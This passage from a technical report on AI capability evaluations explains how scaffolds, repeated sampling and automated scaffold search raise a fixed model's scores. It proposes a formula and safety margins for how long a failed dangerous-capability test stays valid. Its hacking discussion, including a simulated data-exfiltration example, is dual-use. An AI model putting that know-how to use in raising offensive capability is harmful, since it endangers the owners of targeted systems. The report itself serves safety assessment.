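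### The parts of a scaffold

Most scaffolds combine several of these parts:

| Part | How it can raise a score | How it can lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can act and see what happened instead of guessing | The model picks the wrong tool or gets too much output |
| Context and memory handling | A long job still fits in the amount of text the model can read | The scaffold deletes a detail the model needs later |
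| Planning prompts | The model splits a job into steps and keeps track of them | The model sticks to a bad plan |
| Skill documents | The model gets know-how it lacks or wouldn't have thought to use | The advice doesn't fit the task |
| Repeated sampling | One of many attempts may succeed | The scaffold picks a wrong attempt over a right one |
| Self-checking | The model finds its mistakes while it can still fix them | The model approves its own errors or undoes correct work |
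| Calls to other models | A fresh copy or a specialist takes over part of the job | Information gets lost between them |

Repeated sampling can change a score the most with the least effort. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If a program can recognise the successful attempt, the scaffold submits it and the score rises from 5% to about 64%. Without a way to recognise it, the scaffold has to pick an attempt at random and the score stays at 5%.

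Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured several of the other parts separately. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line, and added one part at a time. They tested two fixed models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a whole program after observing how a working copy behaves.

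Tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. Planning and skill documents added less. A set of general-purpose helpers lowered both models' scores. Context compression, which shortens the record of earlier work, also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues think the compression removed requirements the models still needed.

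With every part switched on, the two models' scores rose by 7.4 and 6.2 points. Both gains are larger than any single part achieved, but smaller than the sum of the separate gains from the file tools and the specific helpers. The full version also included the two harmful parts, so a version without them might have done better.

Judging by the logs, a good scaffold can produce these gains by making a model explore less or more, depending on which it needs. When rebuilding a program called jq in the simple scaffold, a model ran the original 133 times, mostly to check unimportant details, and its own version passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the original only 43 times and its version passed 4,425. On another program, the model in the simple scaffold did only three trial runs before it started writing, compared with 45 in the full scaffold.

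### Changing one thing at a time

In the notation of the first section, the gain from a new scaffold is

Δ = s(M, c1) − s(M, c0)

where the configurations c0 and c1 differ only in the scaffold. To measure it, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Run the old configuration again on the same tasks, even if an old score exists.
2. Swap the scaffold. Keep the weights, tasks, scoring, safeguards and budget the same.
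3. Run each configuration at least twice.
4. Compare the results task by task, and check whether the two scaffolds differ more than two runs of the same scaffold do.
5. Read the logs of the failures, and of any successes that look too easy.

Testers most often skip the repeat runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, and switching scaffolds also changed a median of 13%. Switching models changed 26%.

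A single run can therefore mislead. With one DeepSeek model and 445 tasks, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, one scaffold fell 3.4 points behind another. That gap was statistically significant, and a tester would probably have reported it as a real effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The number of tasks in a test limits how small a difference it can reliably detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference about four times in five. Many dangerous-capability tests have only a few dozen tasks, so finding no significant difference on such a test is weak evidence that a new scaffold adds nothing.

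Model K failed all ten attempts to copy a file from a database server. Suppose it succeeds in four out of ten with a new scaffold. If the scaffold made no difference, all four successes would fall among the ten attempts with the new scaffold about 4% of the time (210 of the 4,845 ways to place four successes among twenty attempts). That is fairly good evidence of a gain, but twenty attempts are too few to estimate its size well. A few dozen more attempts in each configuration would narrow the estimate.

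Faulty connections between scaffold and test can look like lack of ability. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when testers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it properly. Leaked answers make models look more capable than they are. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

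"Same budget" needs a definition too. Liu and Han's step limit counted only the main conversation and left out any calls that a helper agent made. Scaffolds also differ in how much text they send with every step. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and a rival scaffold, OpenCode, solved 36, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code, so someone with a fixed amount of money would solve more tasks with OpenCode.

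An equal budget is suitable for measuring what the scaffold itself contributes. To find the most the model could do, the tester should then raise the budget until the score stops rising.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten more on a hacking test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

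The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the amount of computing C′ that would train a model to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

One example is LATS, a scaffold that makes a model try several continuations at each step, judge them and go on from the best. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing to train. GPT-3.5 without LATS would therefore have needed more than ten times its training computing to match that result, so the gain is greater than 10. LATS tried five continuations at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each continuation,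 so each answer took about 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much computing as a direct answer.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Those figures are for methods and models from 2023 and earlier. Many of the methods changed the model's weights through fine-tuning, such as training it to use a calculator or a browser. For methods that left the weights alone, the main estimates were more than 10 for LATS, more than 9 on many tests for prompting a model to reason step by step, and more than 26 on one test for including solved examples in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues got smaller gains for step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

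Expressing a scaffold's improvement as an equivalent amount of extra training works badly for tests where extra training hardly raises the score, because even a small improvement then corresponds to an enormous amount of training. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points for about ten times the training. LATS scored 39 points more than an older scaffold, which is equivalent to multiplying training by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain, since it assumes that a line through two data points continues far beyond both.

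The unit is often undefined for agents. A model without tools can't browse the web or run a program, however long it is trained, so no value of C′ exists. The same is true of most additions an assessor worries about, including Model K's debugger. Davidson and colleagues suggest calculating the gain of one agent scaffold over another, instead of over a model without tools, but they found little data for this.

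### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

More recently, *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds using public results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which lists agents' accuracy and cost. The data covered 18 models on eight benchmarks, in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and scientific programming. HAL usually runs each model in two scaffolds per benchmark, a general one and one designed for that benchmark.

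In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with progress in the models themselves, which they estimate makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, it would take about two years of model progress to produce the same saving.

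A lower price per attempt can also raise an attacker's overall success rate, which an assessor who records only accuracy would miss. If an attempt costs a hundredth of what it used to, an attacker can make a hundred attempts for the same money. An attack that works 1% of the time would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and the attacker can start over after each failure.

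Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Cost and benchmark alone explained about half of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This result probably overstates the effect of scaffolds. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the calculation could fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark, while it gave each model a single effect across all eight. Stronger models also tend to cost more, and the calculation had already accounted for cost, so it may have attributed some of the models' effect to cost. The finding supports recording the scaffold as carefully as the model, but it doesn't mean that a good scaffold can make up for a weak model.

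On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a specialised research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive, or both. When two models both changed scaffolds, they had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, the specialised scaffold improved every model.

The measured gain from a new scaffold depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured most gains against HAL's general scaffold, in which a model does everything by writing Python code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports from the same leaderboard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software work and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Gaps that large suggest the general scaffold held the models back on those tasks. A tester who had used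 it for a first assessment and later switched to the software scaffold would have seen a large apparent gain, mostly because the first assessment under-elicited the model.

Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to their benchmarks that they would help less with other tasks. The data also cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds are improving or how much more they could improve.

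### Letting a program search for a better scaffold

People wrote all those scaffolds by hand, but a model can also rewrite the software around itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent that had a command line and a file editor. In each round, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its failures, proposed an improvement and changed its own code. The program tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code. The underlying models stayed frozen.

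After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, compared with 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long records and a step for reviewing their own work.

A rise of 30 points with fixed weights is large, but Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a bare agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists a score of 49% for a human-written scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the search's best agent used on SWE-bench. If the scores are comparable, the search mostly reproduced what human engineers could already do, and C(t), the best score in any available configuration, hardly changed. The finding still matters to an assessor because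 it means someone with no skill at building scaffolds can get close to the experts' results by running a program.

Searching for a scaffold and scoring it on the same tasks can also exaggerate a gain. *HarnessBank* (2026) avoids this by keeping its test tasks out of the search. According to *Raven* (2026), which republishes the results, the frozen model Qwen3.6-27B improved on withheld tasks in several fields, including command-line work, mathematics and professional tasks.

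*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measured how much of such a gain carries over to other tasks and models. Four rounds of automatic changes to the Claude Code scaffold raised a model's average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to search for those changes. The gain was 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind and 0.03 with a different model, GPT-5.5. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

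*Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites a finding that automatic changes to a harness often make agents more reliable but don't consistently help them solve tasks they had failed before. If that holds for dangerous capabilities, an automated search for a better scaffold would help a model that sometimes succeeds more than one that never does, so an assessor should worry more about a score of one in fifty than about a true zero.

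*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports that newer models are generally better at improving scaffolds. The model that improves a scaffold can be different from the one that runs in it, so an old model with fixed weights may gain from every new model that any company releases. Some agents no longer need a separate search for a better scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-agent, that rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task.

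### Plain scaffolds are hard to beat

Other experiments found that extensive work on scaffolds achieved little. In an early study, METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In a basic scaffold, the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR then gave the June 2023 version better tools and prompts, and had it propose eight actions at every step for a second, specially trained model to choose from. These changes raised the score to 38%, a gain that could have been due to chance.

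OpenAI's training had changed the weights, so only the last eight points are a gain for a fixed model. METR also tested a version of Auto-GPT, whose release in March 2023 had left GPT-4's safety assessment out of date, and it did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A new scaffold can therefore make an assessment incomplete without making the model more capable, and evaluators can only find out whether it adds capability by testing it. METR warned that its tasks didn't measure dangerous abilities, where there might be more left to gain, and that it had tried only some of the known techniques.

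Two years later, METR compared its own scaffolds with commercial products that companies had put far more effort into. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. When METR repeatedly resampled its tasks at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples, so Codex may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

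METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. A likelier explanation is that companies build these products for users who watch and respond. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering to do more work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. METR thinks modest changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve them somewhat.

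*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, so METR's charts miss it. METR's comparison is evidence against this for work a model does alone, but it doesn't show how much the products help a person working with a model, which may matter for misuse.

Updates to a scaffold don't reliably help either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The success rate didn't improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a small gain from any one release, but a steady rise across all 35 would have been easier to detect. Assessors therefore don't need to re-test after every update.

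Liu and Han similarly found that no scaffold was best across all seven models. On the larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds were 5 points or less. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

These findings are compatible with HAL's large gaps, because Liu and Han compared three good coding scaffolds with each other, while HAL often compared a suitable scaffold with an unsuitable one. Another general-purpose scaffold will usually add a few points if the first assessment used a competent one for the task, but it may add thirty points if the first assessment didn't.

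Even good scaffolds sometimes scored differently with the same model. With one model, OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind, apparently because it didn't let the model continue an answer that had hit the length limit. With another, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. An assessor should therefore test several scaffolds with each model and keep the highest score, not the average. Because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, the assessor should also rerun the scaffold that achieved it.

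### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A common argument against worrying about scaffolds is that better models will plan, check their work and build their own tools without help. Hu and colleagues found some support for this argument in public results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to a fuller scaffold called OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its stronger successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain was smaller partly because the successor had fewer failures left to fix, but OpenHands also removed a smaller share of them, about 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

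In their own experiments, the benefit of a more complex scaffold depended on the task. On bug fixing, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the newest models consistently did better in the more complex scaffold. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may have trained their models on. Rebuilding a whole program leaves much more to organise, and weaker models couldn't make use of the scaffold's help.

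Before running five models in three scaffolds, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, recorded a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The results went against this prediction. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. GPT-5.5, also a leading model at the time, had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions, so Starace concluded that a model's family affected its sensitivity more than its strength did.

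The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, contrary to the plan, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), how much scaffolds help stronger models is contested. On current evidence, stronger models need less help with short, familiar tasks but can still gain a lot on long, unfamiliar ones. Serious network attacks and long series of experiments are more like the long, unfamiliar tasks. An assessor therefore shouldn't use small gains on a popular coding benchmark to argue that a new scaffold will make little difference to a dangerous capability.

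Scaffolds can also change whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy itself. Another model did not show this effect. A developer whose safety case relies on the model's good behaviour should therefore measure that behaviour again in a new scaffold.

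### Where to expect large gains

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, explain why hacking is especially open to this kind of improvement. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and can often practise on a copy of the target and start again after each failure. The possible profits also justify spending a lot on computing. Using only eight hours on one high-end chip, and no help from a stronger model, they improved an agent's results on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting point. One of the five methods they studied retrains the model, so not all of their results are for fixed weights.

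Repeated sampling is less useful when the target records earlier attempts. A live system may lock an account or alert its owner after a few failures, leaving little to gain from further attempts. Repeated sampling is also harder to use in biology, where there is usually no quick signal of success, although a remotely run laboratory that returns measurements would provide one.

The other conditions follow from the experiments above. Large gains are likely if the earlier scaffold was weak, unsuitable or missing a tool, if the model already succeeds occasionally or completes most of the steps, and if the task is long enough for planning and checking to matter. A scaffold tuned to the task or model tends to help more than a general one, so testers should include the scaffold in which the developer trained the model. Liu and Han note that the fine-tuned models in *DCAS* lost up to 29 points when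 run in another scaffold.

A new scaffold will probably add little if the model already scores near the maximum, if the testers already used a scaffold as good as any available, or if the model lacks an understanding that no tool or document supplies.

Model K's test meets most of the conditions for a large gain. Success is unmistakable because the file either leaves the server or doesn't. The simulated network can be reset for every attempt, the first scaffold had no debugger, and the model had already found the flaw and crashed the software. The assessor should therefore expect a better scaffold to change the result. The assessor should also run a second series in which the network locks the model out after a few failed attempts, as many real targets would.

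## Estimating how long a result stays valid

Model K's assessor should re-test it now, because the scaffold used in its first test lacked a tool that anyone can install. For models that fail their tests by a wider margin, an assessor needs to estimate the validity period, which is how long a result can still support the decision it was used for. A short formula gives a first estimate. Its least reliable input is the rate at which a fixed model improves as people build new tools and scaffolds for it.

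### A simple formula

The formula needs four numbers:

- S is the ability that the testers measured.
- T is the capability threshold, on the same scale as S.
- u is an allowance for under-elicitation. If u is 1.5, the model could really do 1.5 times as much as the test showed.
- g is the factor by which new tools and scaffolds multiply the fixed model's ability each year.

On the day of the test, the model's true ability is about uS. After t years it is uS × g^t. Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the validity period in years:

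t = ln(T / (uS)) / ln(g)

Task length is a convenient scale for this, as in METR's time horizons. Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 2 hours, the threshold is 8 hours and u is 1.5. (These numbers and the values of g below are only illustrations.) The model's true time horizon is then 3 hours. With g = 4, it doubles every six months and reaches the threshold after about 8.5 months. With g = 2, it reaches the threshold after about 17 months.

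Only the ratio of T to uS matters, so an error of a factor of two in S, T or u moves the expiry date by six months if g is 4 and by a year if g is 2. If uS is already as high as T, the result has no validity period.

### Tools that arrive suddenly

Ability may also grow in jumps. Suppose important tools arrive at random, twice a year on average. The chance that at least one arrives within τ years is 1 − e^(−2τ), which is 63% if tests are six months apart and 39% if they are three months apart.

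Nobody measures the effect of such a tool until the next test is finished. On average the tool arrives halfway between two tests, so the delay is half the interval between tests plus the duration of a test. If a test takes six weeks, the average delay is 4.5 months with six-month intervals and 3 months with three-month intervals, so testing twice as often cuts it by only a third. Shortening the test to two weeks while keeping six-month intervals would help almost as much, reducing the average delay to about 3.5 months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks each.

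In the example with g = 4, a jump that doubles the model's ability is equivalent to six months of growth, so it shortens the validity period from 8.5 months to 2.5. If the jump comes after 2.5 months, the model crosses the threshold immediately.

An assessor who estimates g from past data shouldn't add jumps on top, because the data already include them. If all growth comes from sudden doublings that average two a year, ability typically quadruples in a year, as it does under smooth growth with g = 4. The first doubling takes the model from 3 hours to 6 and the second takes it to 12, past the threshold, so the result expires then. The second doubling comes after a year on average, later than the 8.5 months the smooth formula gives, but there is a 26% chance that both come in the first six months.

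### How far the assumptions hold

Growth rates in AI have changed before, so a constant g is only a convenient assumption. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the time horizons of the best models doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is a factor of just under 4 a year. METR's newer estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a factor of about 10 a year. Both figures compare successive models, so neither is an estimate of g, but they show that a rate based on several years of data can soon be far too low.

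For a fixed model, growth might slow down instead. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may converge on the best available scaffold designs, which would bring quick gains and then little more. Results differ for agents that store lessons from earlier work. In *Synergy* (2026), most of the improvement came early, but in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a series of financial tasks, all four scaffolds gained 6 to 9 points more on later tasks than on earlier ones. Neither study measured growth over months or years, so they can't establish which pattern an assessor should expect.

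The jump calculation assumes that tools arrive independently, but ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT appeared a week apart. If important tools always came in pairs, once a year on average, the chance of an arrival within six months would drop from 63% to 39%. But each pair would multiply ability by 4, enough to push the example model over the threshold, so the chance of crossing it in that time would rise from 26% to 39%. Clustering therefore makes both quiet periods and threshold crossings between tests more likely.

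The formula also assumes that u and g are separate. But some of the apparent growth from later scaffolds may only make up for a poor first scaffold, so an assessor who combines that growth rate with a generous u counts the same gain twice.

The assumption of a single scale is harder to defend. Saying that ability grows by a constant factor requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Task length has this problem too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a scaffold raises a weak model's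 time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, it can't be assumed to raise a stronger model's from 2 hours to 20.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor therefore can't infer from a 2-hour time horizon whether the model can do a particular dangerous 3-hour task.

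S and T may also come from different kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated time horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If a threshold refers to messy real work but the test uses tidy tasks, the formula could make a result expire years too early. But an attacker who can retry after each failure has a job more like the tidy tasks, so assessors shouldn't discount their scores by that much.

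Finally, real thresholds are mostly written in words. OpenAI's second tier for biology refers to giving novices meaningful help, and somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to that. T is therefore partly a judgement, and two reasonable experts could easily choose values that differ by a factor of two.

### When g and S are uncertain

In the example, the result lasts 29 months if g is 1.5, 17 months if it is 2, 8.5 months if it is 4 and 5.7 months if it is 8. An assessor who considers these four values equally likely might average the periods and get 15 months. But the result expires well before then if g is 4 or 8, so there is a 50% chance that it has expired by month 15. To be reasonably sure that the result is still valid, the assessor has to calculate the period using a value near the top of the plausible range for g.

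The measurement itself can be just as uncertain. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If g is 4, its two ends give expiry dates almost 22 months apart for any threshold well above 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model had solved most of the others.

The human task times behind these figures add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, a true S of 4.6 hours instead of 2 would leave a validity period of little more than a month. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, equal to two or three months of growth if g is 4. The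 doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. People can therefore know quite well how fast AI is improving and still be unsure how far a particular model is from a threshold.

### What the data on fixed models show

To estimate g properly, testers would have to keep one model's weights fixed and score it on the same tasks for a year or more as new scaffolds came out. No such series seems to exist for dangerous capabilities. The closest thing is the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, where developers have submitted many combinations of model and scaffold.

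OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% in Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which analysed 166 runs submitted up to September 2026, shows GPT-4o at 38–39% in Agentless and another scaffold, AutoCodeRover. It scored only 26% in a scaffold from the software company EPAM.

Percentages have to be converted into task length before they can go into the formula. One rough way is to assume that the odds of success halve when task length doubles. GPT-4o's gain of about six points is then equivalent to multiplying task length by 1.3. If that gain took a year, g would be about 1.3 and the example result would stay valid for nearly four years. But developers had little reason to keep improving scaffolds for GPT-4o once better models were available, so the figure probably reflects how much work they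 did rather than how much the model could have improved.

A second case points to faster growth. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports three submissions, from different dates, that paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Using the same conversion, the increase from 198 to 314 multiplies task length by about 2.6. If that increase took a year, g would be 2.6; if it took six months, 6.6.

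Part of the rise in this case may come from new weights, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Developers had written model names inconsistently and sometimes left out the date that identifies a version, so Liu and colleagues had to standardise the names by hand. This case also has the largest difference of five such cases. In the other four, the best and worst submissions differed by only 13 to 41 tasks, and some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs.

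Bulut also found that repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error could explain. The cause could be a new scaffold version, a different number of attempts or chance, but the names don't show which. A leaderboard that recorded the full configuration of each run would be far more useful for estimating g.

Smaller updates seem to add very little. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code and found no significant improvement, although at typical release rates those releases would span less than six months. In *DCAS*, a fine-tuned model scored 55.8% with the release of Claude Code used for its training and 57.2% with a newer one.

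Differences between scaffolds also give a rough idea of how much there is to gain. Bulut attributed 88% of the variation in ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing of the two. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5% for the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. Based on the underlying variances, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 on SWE-bench. If scaffolds in general improved that much in a year, g for coding would be about 1.6 to 2.5.

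That is a guess about change over time from data that mostly show differences between scaffolds, and the data are weak. Bulut's 95% interval for the scaffold's share on SWE-bench runs from 2% to 39%. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so the results don't show what a scaffold would do for a model picked at random. On a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds changed two models' scores by less than 2 points and a third model's by 7.5. But the first two had already solved at least 95% of the tasks, so they had almost no room to improve.

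OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, which usually means newer models saw the tasks or answers during training. This matters less for estimating g, because a fixed model isn't trained further. Its score could still rise for the wrong reasons if developers tune a scaffold to the public tasks or let the model look up answers online.

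For coding, values of g from just above 1 to about 3 seem most plausible, but because of the EPAM case, nobody can rule out 6 or more. For hacking and biology, any value is little more than a guess. Hacking scores may well grow faster than ordinary coding scores, since a model that lacks a necessary tool can score zero until somebody supplies it.

Better data would not be hard to collect. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) has a suitable design for agents that write their own tools and notes. It keeps the weights fixed, saves the tools and notes at successive checkpoints, and scores each version on tasks the agent did not learn from. An evaluator could do the same with public scaffolds by running one archived model every three months in the best scaffold then available. Organisations that upgrade their own test software could also run a few old models in both the old and new versions. Epoch AI could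 do this for the significant scaffold upgrade of February 2026 that it reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap that an assessor requires between a measured result and the threshold. With the formula, the assessor can work backwards from how long the result has to last. Let H be the time in years until the next result arrives, which is the interval between tests plus the duration of the next test. Let J be an allowance for one sudden jump. The measured ability then has to satisfy

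S ≤ T / (u × J × g^H)

If tests run every six months and each takes six weeks, H is 7.5 months, or 0.625 years. The table uses the same 8-hour threshold and u = 1.5.

| g | How long a measured 2 hours stays valid | Highest S that lasts until the next result | The same, allowing for one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29 months | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 2 | 17 months | 3.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
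| 4 | 8.5 months | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 8 | 5.7 months | 1.5 hours | 0.7 hours |

If g is 4, the model with a 2-hour result passes if no jump occurs but fails if the assessor allows for one doubling. Because g is so uncertain, the allowance for a jump deserves at least as much thought as g does. A sensible J is the largest gain that one new scaffold has brought on a comparable task where the earlier scaffold was already competent. S should be the upper end of the measured range, and u can come from how much a second team added with the tools available at the time.

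OpenAI takes a similar position in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving, it treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse. It also says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is the right way to read a failed test, but the framework doesn't specify the size of the margins, so outsiders can't check whether they were wide enough.

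The main objection to wide margins is that they make every strong model appear to exceed the threshold. In the table's row for g = 4, the developer has to treat any model with a measured time horizon above 2.2 hours as if it had reached 8. Leaving room for a doubling lowers the limit to 1.1 hours, about a seventh of the threshold. A threshold that every new model exceeds no longer helps decide which models need stronger safeguards, and those safeguards also block some legitimate users.

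How much this matters depends on how fast new models improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow from 2.2 hours to 8 in about seven months, and from 1.1 hours to 8 in about ten. For a developer's leading models, the wide margin therefore means introducing safeguards seven to ten months early. That is a real burden, but a modest one if the potential harm is severe. For a small model that stays well below the threshold for years, an overly wide margin would impose the same burden for much longer.

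The objection is strongest when a poor test makes the margin wide. An assessor who used the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval would have to treat a model measured at 12 hours as a 66-hour one, before allowing for any growth. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, so that test could not have checked a higher threshold.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A leading developer can afford that more easily than an outside evaluator. Even so, spending money to narrow the uncertainty in S and u is better than continuing to widen the margin, because a precise measurement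 lets a developer clear the weaker models with more confidence.

### When a newer model overtakes the old one

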